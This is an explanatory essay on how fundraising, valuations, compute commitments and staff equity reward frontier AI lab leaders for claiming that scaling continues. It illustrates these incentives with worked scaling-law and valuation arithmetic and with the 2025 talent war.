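# How fundraising, valuations and hiring reward AI lab leaders for saying that scaling continues

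## What does it mean to say that AI scaling continues?

Scaling means improving AI models by making them larger or using more data or computing power. The frontier labs, which build the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab. They all rely on scaling, and their leaders regularly make continuation claims, which are public statements that progress from scaling is continuing or will continue.

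Scaling is expensive. A lab needs investors to pay for the chips and researchers to choose it over its rivals, and both groups have more reason to say yes if they expect the next model to be much better than the last. So a lab's leader has a motive to say that scaling continues. That doesn't make the claim false, since a leader who sincerely believed it would say the same thing. But the claim can mean several quite different things, and it has to be clear which one is meant before anyone can judge whether a leader is making it from motive or belief.

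### Compute, pretraining and reasoning models

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The word also refers to the chips that do the calculating. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The training software compares each prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. The loss, or prediction error, measures how far off the predictions are on average, so a lower loss means better predictions.

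Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so using more compute at that point also improves the result. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company's o1, an early reasoning model, "represents a new scaling paradigm", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. "More compute" can therefore mean a bigger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning, or more time per answer.

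Outsiders know much less about the newer kinds of scaling. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the well-known ones for pretraining. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Anthropic was seeing the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks.

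### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to compute, data or model size. The best-known ones for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which tested models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute increased, provided that neither of the other two was a bottleneck. Four of the paper's ten authors (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei) are among Anthropic's seven co-founders, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), but they measured this effect before they had any Anthropic shares to sell.

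*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C⁻ᵅ

Here L is the loss and C is compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, because text is never perfectly predictable. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for compute. At α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which is a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by about 11%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

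Suppose a first training run costs $10 million, the price of compute stays the same, and we set the reducible error after that run to 1.

| Cost of the run | Reducible error | Cut since the previous run | Extra spending per 0.01 of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.000 | – | – |
| $100 million | 0.891 | 0.109 | $8 million |
| $1 billion | 0.794 | 0.097 | $93 million |
| $10 billion | 0.708 | 0.086 | $1.04 billion |

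Every row fits the curve exactly, but a hundredth of a point of improvement costs more than a hundred times as much in the last row as in the second. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that power-law improvement "does not imply constant marginal benefit". So "the scaling law still holds" and "returns are diminishing" can both be true of the same model, and people who cite one against the other may not disagree. Whether the $10 billion run is worth paying for depends on how useful the lower error is, which the formula doesn't measure.

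The exponent is less certain than the arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve to the total loss, with no floor. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by a factor of more than two. If α were 0.10, ten times the compute would cut reducible error by about 21%, and halving it would take about a thousand times the compute. That is far less compute than the lower exponent implies, but each further halving would still multiply the requirement by about a thousand.

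The formula is also a description of past experiments, and nobody has derived it as a law of nature. The general pattern has held, but the advice on how to use extra compute has already changed once. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into larger models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla, a later model with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because it was trained on four times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, but they wrote that it "must flatten out eventually". A forecast for a run ten times larger than any before it is therefore an extrapolation, though such extrapolations have a decent record.

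### Four readings of the claim

On 14 November 2024, amid press reports of a slowdown, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". In *AI Quotation of the Year*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) took this to mean that AI would keep advancing to superhuman ability and beyond, helped by new chips and algorithms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, replied to Altman within hours, pointing to reports of diminishing returns and asking, "where is GPT-5?" The post is too short to show whether Altman meant AI progress in general, as O'Toole assumed, or the gains from bigger models, which Marcus was disputing.

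A continuation claim has at least four readings, and a different observation would sink each.

Reading (a), the narrowest, is that pretraining error still follows the fitted law. Amodei made this claim to Patel when he said of the pretraining scaling laws, "Those have continued going." A lab could test it by training a model with, say, ten times the compute of its largest so far, split between model size and data according to the formula. Reading (a) would be false if the loss came out clearly above the forecast and engineers could find no fault in the run. But labs keep the loss figures for frontier models private, so the people best placed to refute the claim work for the people making it.

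Reading (b) is that more compute produces abilities that users notice. Altman made a strong version of this claim in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*: "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He meant gains in "intelligence", which he said roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run a model. In support, he cited the accuracy of the scaling laws over many orders of magnitude. But the published laws for pretraining predict loss, and the evidence on how loss translates into intelligence is mixed.

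*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. When the ratio of data to model size was held fixed, a simple power law in training compute accurately described scores on twelve popular benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, finds that the link between pretraining loss and capability is "not always predictable or even monotonic", meaning that a model can get better at prediction and worse at a task. It also finds that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training data stays the same. Marcus objects more broadly that the measures that scaled were never the ones that mattered, a point he repeated in an essay for Fortune (2025).

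A fair test of reading (b) would keep the training method fixed, raise the compute tenfold, and have users compare the two models blind. If the users had no preference and hard tests showed no gain, the claim would fail even if the loss had fallen exactly as predicted. Benchmarks alone aren't quite enough, because a model can gain points on a test that no customer cares about.

Leaders do not always distinguish (a) from (b). When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, its chief research officer Mark Chen called it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. The Decoder reported Chen's explanation that OpenAI can project the improvement to expect from an order of magnitude more computing power and efficiency gains, and that the model matched the projection. This is reading (a) if he meant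 an improvement in loss, but reading (b) if he meant an improvement in what the model can do for a subscriber, which a subscriber could dispute.

In reading (c), progress continues from all sources combined, including more compute, better data and better algorithms. For example, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind the swings in public mood there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". This kind of claim is very hard to refute. If pretraining slows, reinforcement learning can sustain the trend, and if that slows too, a new algorithm may do so. Six months without progress can be called a pause. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of annotated extracts, compares this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips improve steadily, which people kept reinterpreting so that it would still hold.

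Reading (c) may well be true, but it can be tested only once somebody specifies a measure and a time period. For example, it could count as false if no lab beats the existing records on a chosen set of tests for a year. Leaders seldom specify these terms, so they risk little by making the claim.

Reading (d) carries a real risk for the speaker, because it says that a named ability will arrive by a named date. Such a claim is easy to refute, however, only if the speaker has also specified what counts and where. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing, as he later recalled the forecast to Patel, "90% of the lines of code in three to six months". Counting lines of code after six months would test this, but the result could depend on whose code was counted. Amodei went on to say that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, while a count of all the world's code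 might have come out differently. Altman's forecast of January 2025 was less specific. He wrote that the year might see the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "join the workforce", as Nolan reported. He gave a clear date, but "might" also allowed for it not happening, and nobody had defined what joining the workforce meant.

Amodei made all four kinds of claim in his interview with Patel. He said that the pretraining laws had held, that performance on a wide range of tasks improved with more reinforcement learning, that models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student towards professional work, and that the coding forecast had come true. Each statement may be correct, but an investor would be mistaken to treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

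### Who pays for the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic grew on money from outside investors. A private company usually raises such money in a funding round, where it sells investors new shares, and so part ownership of the company, at an agreed price. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, and reportedly another $11 billion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

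A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A post-money valuation includes the new cash. Investors pay only part of that sum. If OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is post-money, the November investors bought a little under 1% of the company, and the share price they accepted was used to value the other 99%.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a public stock market. The company must first file a prospectus (in the United States, on Form S-1), and after the IPO anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*) and plans to list in 2027. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* that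 the IPO was the largest ever. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Existing holders sold the rest, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that none of the money from those shares goes to the company.

In its filing, Anthropic describes building frontier AI as "one of the most important and capital-intensive endeavors in history". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, attributes the company's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 to an accounting revaluation of notes as the share price rose, and calculates that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. ABC News therefore seems to have misread the loss as a sign of how much the company was spending.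 The pressure to raise money comes from what Anthropic has promised to spend, which by Mowshowitz's count is roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres came to more than $665 billion in July, according to a report that Deutscher cites. Neither company could meet its commitments from the cash it had on hand, so the rest has to come from customers, lenders or buyers of shares.

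xAI, Elon Musk's lab, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX held its own IPO that June, so what Musk says about xAI's models now reaches the owners of a listed company whose main business used to be launching rockets and satellites.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab each draw on the profits of a parent company that earns most of its money from advertising. Their leaders have no separate shares in the lab to sell to outsiders, which makes them a useful comparison. The comparison is imperfect because profits no longer cover all the spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

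## How does a belief about scaling turn into a valuation?

A frontier lab pays for compute before it knows what the resulting model will be worth, and investors provide the money. They decide what to pay for a share by estimating what the lab will earn, mostly from models that don't exist yet, and those earnings depend heavily on whether scaling continues. So anything that changes investors' minds about scaling also changes the price they will pay.

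### Paying for future models

Anthropic spends much of its money on models before they earn revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its revenue has only recently begun to cover its compute bill. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

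Investors who bought Anthropic shares in early 2025 were therefore hoping for large future profits from a company that was losing money on every measure. The standard way to value such a company is to forecast its free cash flow (what is left of revenue after operating costs, taxes and investment) for each future year, then reduce each year's figure using a discount rate, because later money is worth less and may never arrive. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 25 cents today at a discount rate of 15%, and about 39 cents at 10%.

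Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, ran this calculation backwards by asking how much annual revenue OpenAI would need in ten years to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Its revenue at the time was running at about $24 billion a year. With a 15% discount rate and a cash margin that climbs to 25% of revenue, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion, which means growth of 49% a year for a decade. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, it would need $347 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the company's value came from cash that would arrive after the tenth year.

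A price like that is very sensitive to growth. Growth of 20% a year would be strong for most companies, but if we put it into Peterson's formula and keep the rest of his first set of assumptions, OpenAI is worth about $104 billion instead of $852 billion.

Scaling affects the valuation indirectly, through the growth rate in the formula. Customers spend more when a new model can do work that the old one couldn't, and a lab whose models stopped improving would probably have to cut its prices as rivals caught up. But a lab that gave up on scaling could also stop paying for ever larger training runs and keep more of its revenue. A stall would therefore leave a lab with some value, but much less than investors have been paying for.

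### A worked example: OpenAI's October 2024 round

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, so the new investors got 4.2% of the company. Six weeks later, Altman posted "there is no wall".

Suppose investors saw only two possible futures. If scaling continued, OpenAI would be worth $300 billion in today's money, and if it stalled, $20 billion. These two values are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has published the ones that investors really used. If p is the probability that investors gave to scaling continuing, a fair price satisfies:

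157 = 300p + 20(1 − p)

This gives p = 137/280, or about 49%. Each additional percentage point of belief adds $2.8 billion to the valuation, or 1% of the difference in the company's value between the two futures.

If investors became ten percentage points less confident that scaling will continue, the valuation would fall by $28 billion to about $129 billion, and OpenAI would have to sell 5.1% of itself to raise the same $6.6 billion.

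The existing holders' stake is worth $150.4 billion after the round at the original price and $122.4 billion at the lower price, a loss of $28 billion. They would have lost $26.8 billion of this from the lower price alone, even if they had still given up only 4.2% of the company. The remaining $1.2 billion comes from extra dilution, because the company has to sell more new shares, which further reduces their percentage stake. Founders, earlier investors and staff with shares bear the loss in proportion to what they own.

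The repricing is a paper loss that reverses if confidence returns, but the dilution is permanent. If scaling did continue and OpenAI became worth $300 billion, the extra 0.9% that it had sold to doubtful investors would be worth about $2.7 billion. A leader who sincerely believes in scaling therefore has the same good reason as a cynical one to persuade investors before selling them shares. The sincere leader also believes that doubtful investors would be paying less than the shares are worth.

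The probability of 49% shouldn't be taken as a measurement. The same $157 billion is consistent with very different beliefs, depending on the two values we start from:

| Value if scaling continues | Value if it stalls | Implied probability | Valuation after a ten-point fall | Share sold for $6.6 billion after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 billion | 57% | $147 billion | 4.5% |
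| $300 billion | $20 billion | 49% | $129 billion | 5.1% |
| $800 billion | $20 billion | 18% | $79 billion | 8.4% |

In the last row, success is unlikely but would be worth a great deal, so a ten-point loss of confidence halves the valuation. In hindsight, this row may be closer to how investors thought. OpenAI's next round, in March 2025, valued it at $300 billion, according to Peterson's list of rounds. If OpenAI could never have been worth more than that, investors would have needed to be certain of success to justify the price.

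Investors in private rounds usually get preferred shares, which may carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Peterson notes that applying the price of preferred shares to every share can overstate the company's value. Part of the $157 billion headline valuation may therefore reflect the investors' protections rather than their optimism.

The arithmetic works the same way in a public offering. Anthropic planned to sell shares at $70 to $78 each but sold them at $83 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It received $91.6 billion from the IPO and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to suppliers at the same price, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). At $70 a share, it would have had to issue about 263 million more shares to raise the same total.

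### How far can a leader's words move the price?

So far the example assumes the change in belief. But investors know that a lab leader has a motive to say that scaling continues, so they should discount the claim. How much they should discount it depends on how likely the leader would have been to say the same thing if scaling had stalled.

Suppose investors start with a 49% probability that scaling is continuing, and believe a lab leader would certainly say so if it were. If they think there is a 90% chance that the leader would say the same during a stall, then by Bayes' rule hearing the claim raises their probability to only about 52%. That still adds about $7 billion to the valuation in the example. If they trust the leader more, and put the chance of hearing the claim during a stall at 50%, their probability rises to 66% and the valuation rises by $47 billion. A reputation for candour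 can therefore add a lot to the valuation, which gives a leader some reason to protect it.

Once investors expect every lab leader to say that scaling continues, a leader who doesn't say it appears to have bad news. Even a leader who is privately unsure may then feel pressure to say it, so investors learn very little from the claim. But large investors can ask to see results from unreleased models before they invest, and those results should count for more than a post on social media.

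### What the labs have told investors

Anthropic made the argument directly in an early fundraising deck that leaked in 2023. TechCrunch, which obtained the deck, reported that the company hoped to raise up to $5 billion and planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic predicted that such models could start to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

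The argument depends heavily on that last step, because scaling could continue and still be a poor investment if every lab got the same gains and competition eliminated their profits. An investor who believes that the leaders will pull away for good has to consider the size of the payoff as well as its probability, and has to buy now. In the worked example's terms, the deck argued for a higher p and a much higher value if scaling continues.

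In September 2025, Altman linked scaling to revenue in a blog post tied to Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* quotes the post's main commercial claim, that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue." He imagined that ten gigawatts of compute (measured by the electricity the chips draw) might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth, and said that nobody would want to choose between them. He attached a condition, writing that amazing things would be possible "if AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will".

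Altman's sentence about revenue doesn't distinguish between using compute to serve customers and using it to train models. A lab with more customers than it can serve will earn more by adding chips, even if its models never improve again. Spending on a bigger training run raises revenue only if the new model is better in ways that people will pay for. An investor could accept the point about serving customers, which is close to common sense, and mistakenly take it as evidence that bigger training runs will pay off.

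OpenAI made the first point in a 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Tae Kim described in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI said that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and that it planned to reach 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic would have only 7 or 8 by the end of 2027, and argued that "compute is now a product constraint". This pitch presents heavy spending as an advantage in itself. A claim about capacity is also easier to check than a forecast about intelligence, because customers notice when a service runs out of capacity.

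Anthropic's prospectus is more ambitious. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. The 2023 deck also described a race with a decisive lead, but now AI research as well as compute is supposed to produce that lead, so the claim is about progress from all sources combined.

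Investors may also be paying for more than better chatbots. Peterson searched public documents for other sources of income and found proposals for licensing fees, payments tied to results, and ownership stakes in businesses that use AI. He considers drug royalties, for example. Most of these would still require much more capable models, so they raise the value of building such models more than they reduce a lab's dependence on building them.

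### Money with conditions attached

Some investors provide only part of the money upfront. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic, but only $5 billion was upfront. The other $20 billion was tied to milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon reportedly also made $35 billion of its 2026 investment in OpenAI conditional.

A milestone helps when an investor and a lab disagree about the future. An investor who is less optimistic than the lab can wait for more evidence before paying the rest, and a lab that believes its own forecast expects to collect in full. This makes funding depend less on what the lab predicts, because the lab has to reach the milestone to receive the rest. But if the milestone is vague enough that the lab has some say in whether it has been met, the lab may be tempted to say it has been met when it hasn't.

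Some funding conditions depend on the supplier's performance instead of the lab's. Amazon has also given Anthropic a credit facility. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, it becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Anthropic can therefore borrow more as more chips arrive, whatever the chips turn out to produce. The facility expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing.

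Announced totals call for caution partly because some of the money is conditional. Peterson describes the $122 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round as committed capital, and notes that the $65 billion Anthropic announced that May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Totals that include promised money make investors look more convinced than their cash payments do.

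Many of the investors are also suppliers, which makes the price even harder to interpret. In its April deal with Amazon, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The suppliers that bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the IPO were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on that company's chips at a 50% profit margin, the chip company could lose half its investment and still break even. It can afford to pay more for the shares than an investor with nothing to sell, so its willingness to buy is weaker evidence that it believes in scaling.

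The Decoder reports that critics of Nvidia's plan for OpenAI called it circular investment and compared it with the late 1990s, when telecoms suppliers lent their customers the money to buy equipment and demand later collapsed. It adds that the AI companies, in contrast, already have real revenue from their products. That difference has grown since. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and circular deals with suppliers can't account for the thousands of businesses that use its models.

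### How belief can help make itself true

These steps form a loop. Investors who believe that scaling continues supply cheap capital, and the lab uses it to buy compute, which helps it produce a better model and serve more customers. The next investors see the results and pay a higher price. If investors stop believing that scaling continues, capital gets more expensive, the lab trains a smaller model, and the disappointing result seems to confirm their doubts.

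Anthropic's history fits the first version. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, about 28 times what it hoped to raise in 2023. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, by Parekh's figures. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that the company forecast up to $18 billion for 2026, and it passed that figure well before the end of September. Investors who took the optimistic forecasts seriously did better than those who discounted them.

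But the loop can't make just any claim true. Money buys compute but doesn't change the exponent in a scaling law. If ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 11%, more funding would get the lab to that 11% sooner but wouldn't raise it to 20%. Funding also can't make customers want what the lower error provides. The next big training run does need funding, so a widespread belief that scaling has ended could confirm itself by preventing the run, whereas a widespread belief that scaling continues would only fund a run whose results could still contradict it.

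A lab leader who says "we will keep improving" to raise the money for improving isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Whether the promise was reasonable depends on what the leader knew about the prospects for scaling. Anthropic's rise is also weaker evidence for this loop of promises and funding than it looks, since its revenue came largely from coding tools that companies wanted to buy, and a good product would have attracted money under almost any theory of scaling.

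### The cost of having committed

To get compute in time, a lab has to commit to buying it years before it knows what demand will be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion in commitments, up from roughly $800 billion in the first version two weeks earlier. Most of this is for computing. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

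Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline.

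Rough arithmetic shows how much growth could slip before this became dangerous. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November share sales added $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $249 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion until the end of 2030, it would bring in another $288 billion. The combined $538 billion would cover the $451.6 billion and leave about $86 billion over four years for salaries and all other costs. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would be about $58 billion short of the $451.6 billion, even before salaries and other costs.

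Anthropic could probably survive a long pause in its growth, largely because of the price investors paid in November. It could also back out of some spending, since its $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. But Peterson cites a Reuters report on an earlier tally of at least $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic either couldn't cancel or had to pay for regardless of use.

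OpenAI's forecasts leave less margin for error. Peterson cites a Financial Times report of a private presentation in which the company projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. That money has to come from investors and lenders, who would be less willing to provide it if progress slowed, even though OpenAI would then need it more.

Amodei has talked about this danger more openly than most. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, he said that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. He joked to Fortune that some rivals were trying to buy enough data centres to "over-leverage" themselves. He explained that too little capacity would send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, so the company planned for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts.

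Caution about capacity was expensive too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The company blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on this spending and on $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Tae Kim had argued months earlier that Altman's bigger bet on capacity looked like the right one.

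These contracts are some evidence that the leaders mean what they say, because a lab that privately expected scaling to stall would be foolish to promise $900.9 billion for compute. The evidence would be stronger if the leaders bore the losses themselves. If growth fails, shareholders and suppliers will lose most of the money, while a founder who got shares at the start can still be rich after those shares lose nearly all their value. Once a lab has signed, it needs investors to keep believing that scaling will continue until the payments end, so its leaders have even more reason to keep saying it will.

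## How do hiring and share ownership reward the claim?

Good researchers can choose between several labs, and they want enough compute to run their experiments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Information in July 2025 that recruits now asked for as few people to manage and as many GPUs (AI chips) as possible. Researchers also want to contribute to important results, which is more likely at a lab whose models keep improving. Much of their pay comes in shares, so they earn more if the lab grows. A leader who convinces a recruit that scaling continues makes the job more attractive for all three reasons, without the lab spending more.

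### What a share grant is worth

Labs usually pay staff in restricted stock units or options. A restricted stock unit becomes a share once the employee has stayed long enough. An option lets the employee buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, normally the share's value on the day of the grant.

Suppose a lab valued at $100 billion gives a new researcher restricted stock worth $2 million. A second recruit gets options on the same number of shares, and an older colleague holds options from when the lab was worth $10 billion. If the lab sells no new shares, the awards would pay out as follows, before tax:

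| Award | Valuation halves | Valuation unchanged | Valuation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted stock | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| New options | $0 | $0 | $2.0 million |
| Old options | $0.8 million | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |

In practice the lab would probably sell new shares. If new investors ended up with 10% of the company at its doubled value, the restricted stock would pay $3.6 million instead of $4 million.

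If the recruit thinks that doubling and halving are equally likely, the restricted stock is worth $2.5 million on average. If the lab's leader persuades the recruit that the chance of doubling is 70%, the average rises to $3.1 million. A rival would have to add $600,000 in cash to make up the difference.

A high valuation can also make hiring harder, because the shares have less room to rise. In *For AI startups, a billion-dollar dilemma* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2024), the chief executive of Lightning AI says he was putting off a funding round partly for this reason. Matthew Schulman, who runs the pay-data company Pave, says in the same article that OpenAI, then worth about $90 billion, would have to reach about $1 trillion for its shares to rise tenfold. An investor they interviewed disagreed that high valuations put recruits off, because the best recruits want to join the best companies,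 and those have high valuations.

OpenAI has since passed that mark, with a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. Staff who took shares in 2024 made large gains, though dilution kept these below the roughly fourteenfold rise in the company's valuation. A recruit who joins now would need a valuation of more than $12.5 trillion for a tenfold gain. So the leader of an expensive lab has to convince recruits that progress will not only continue but go further than investors have already paid for.

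### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta had plenty of money and compute in 2025, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Both companies confirmed the deal, but the pay packages Meta offered to individual researchers are much less certain.

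Altman said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that Altman was exaggerating, and that Meta offered such sums for only a few senior roles and as a combination of several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, denied that they had received $100 million bonuses.

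The largest figures come from press reports. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. A Meta spokesman disputed that account. Bosworth's reply confirms that Meta made some very large offers, but none of these amounts.

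Altman answered the offers with a continuation claim. On the same podcast, he argued that people comparing the two companies would see that OpenAI had a much better chance of delivering superintelligence and might end up more valuable. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, and several colleagues had joined Meta.

Belief in OpenAI's future alone had not kept everyone from leaving, so the company then offered more money. Mark Chen told staff in a memo obtained by Wired that the company was "recalibrating comp", and in August The Verge reported special bonuses for about 1,000 employees, some worth millions of dollars.

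Amodei, by contrast, told Kantrowitz that Anthropic would not break its fixed pay levels to match individual offers, and that many of its staff had turned Meta down. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. This fits the idea that a lab with rising prospects can recruit for less money. But many of Anthropic's staff also chose it for its focus on safety, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from expectations about scaling.

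### Turning shares into cash

Staff at a private company can't easily sell their shares, so labs arrange tender offers, in which investors buy from staff and other early holders. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to press reports. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. Staff may have sold less than this because they expected the price to rise, although individual limits on sales could also explain some of the difference.

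An earlier tender offer came much closer to Altman's "there is no wall" post. Within two weeks, CNBC reported that SoftBank would buy up to $1.5 billion of shares from OpenAI staff at the same price as in the October 2024 funding round. The post therefore can't have raised the price. At most, it could have affected how many people wanted to sell.

In September, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman had ruled out an IPO in 2026, so OpenAI's staff still depend on private sales. According to press reports, Anthropic bought back staff shares in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion and planned a tender offer for early 2026 at $350 billion or more. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some staff sold part of their holdings privately before the listing.

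The listing let staff sell much more. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the maximum at 315 million shares, including shares held by former staff, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders. At that day's closing price of $97.17, those shares would have sold for about $30.6 billion, more than four times OpenAI's October 2025 tender. Nobody outside the company knows how many people sold.

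More shares become available in stages, with up to 303 million on 15 December and up to another 303 million on 5 January. These include shares held by investors as well as staff. What Amodei says about the next model during these months can therefore affect the price his colleagues get for their shares.

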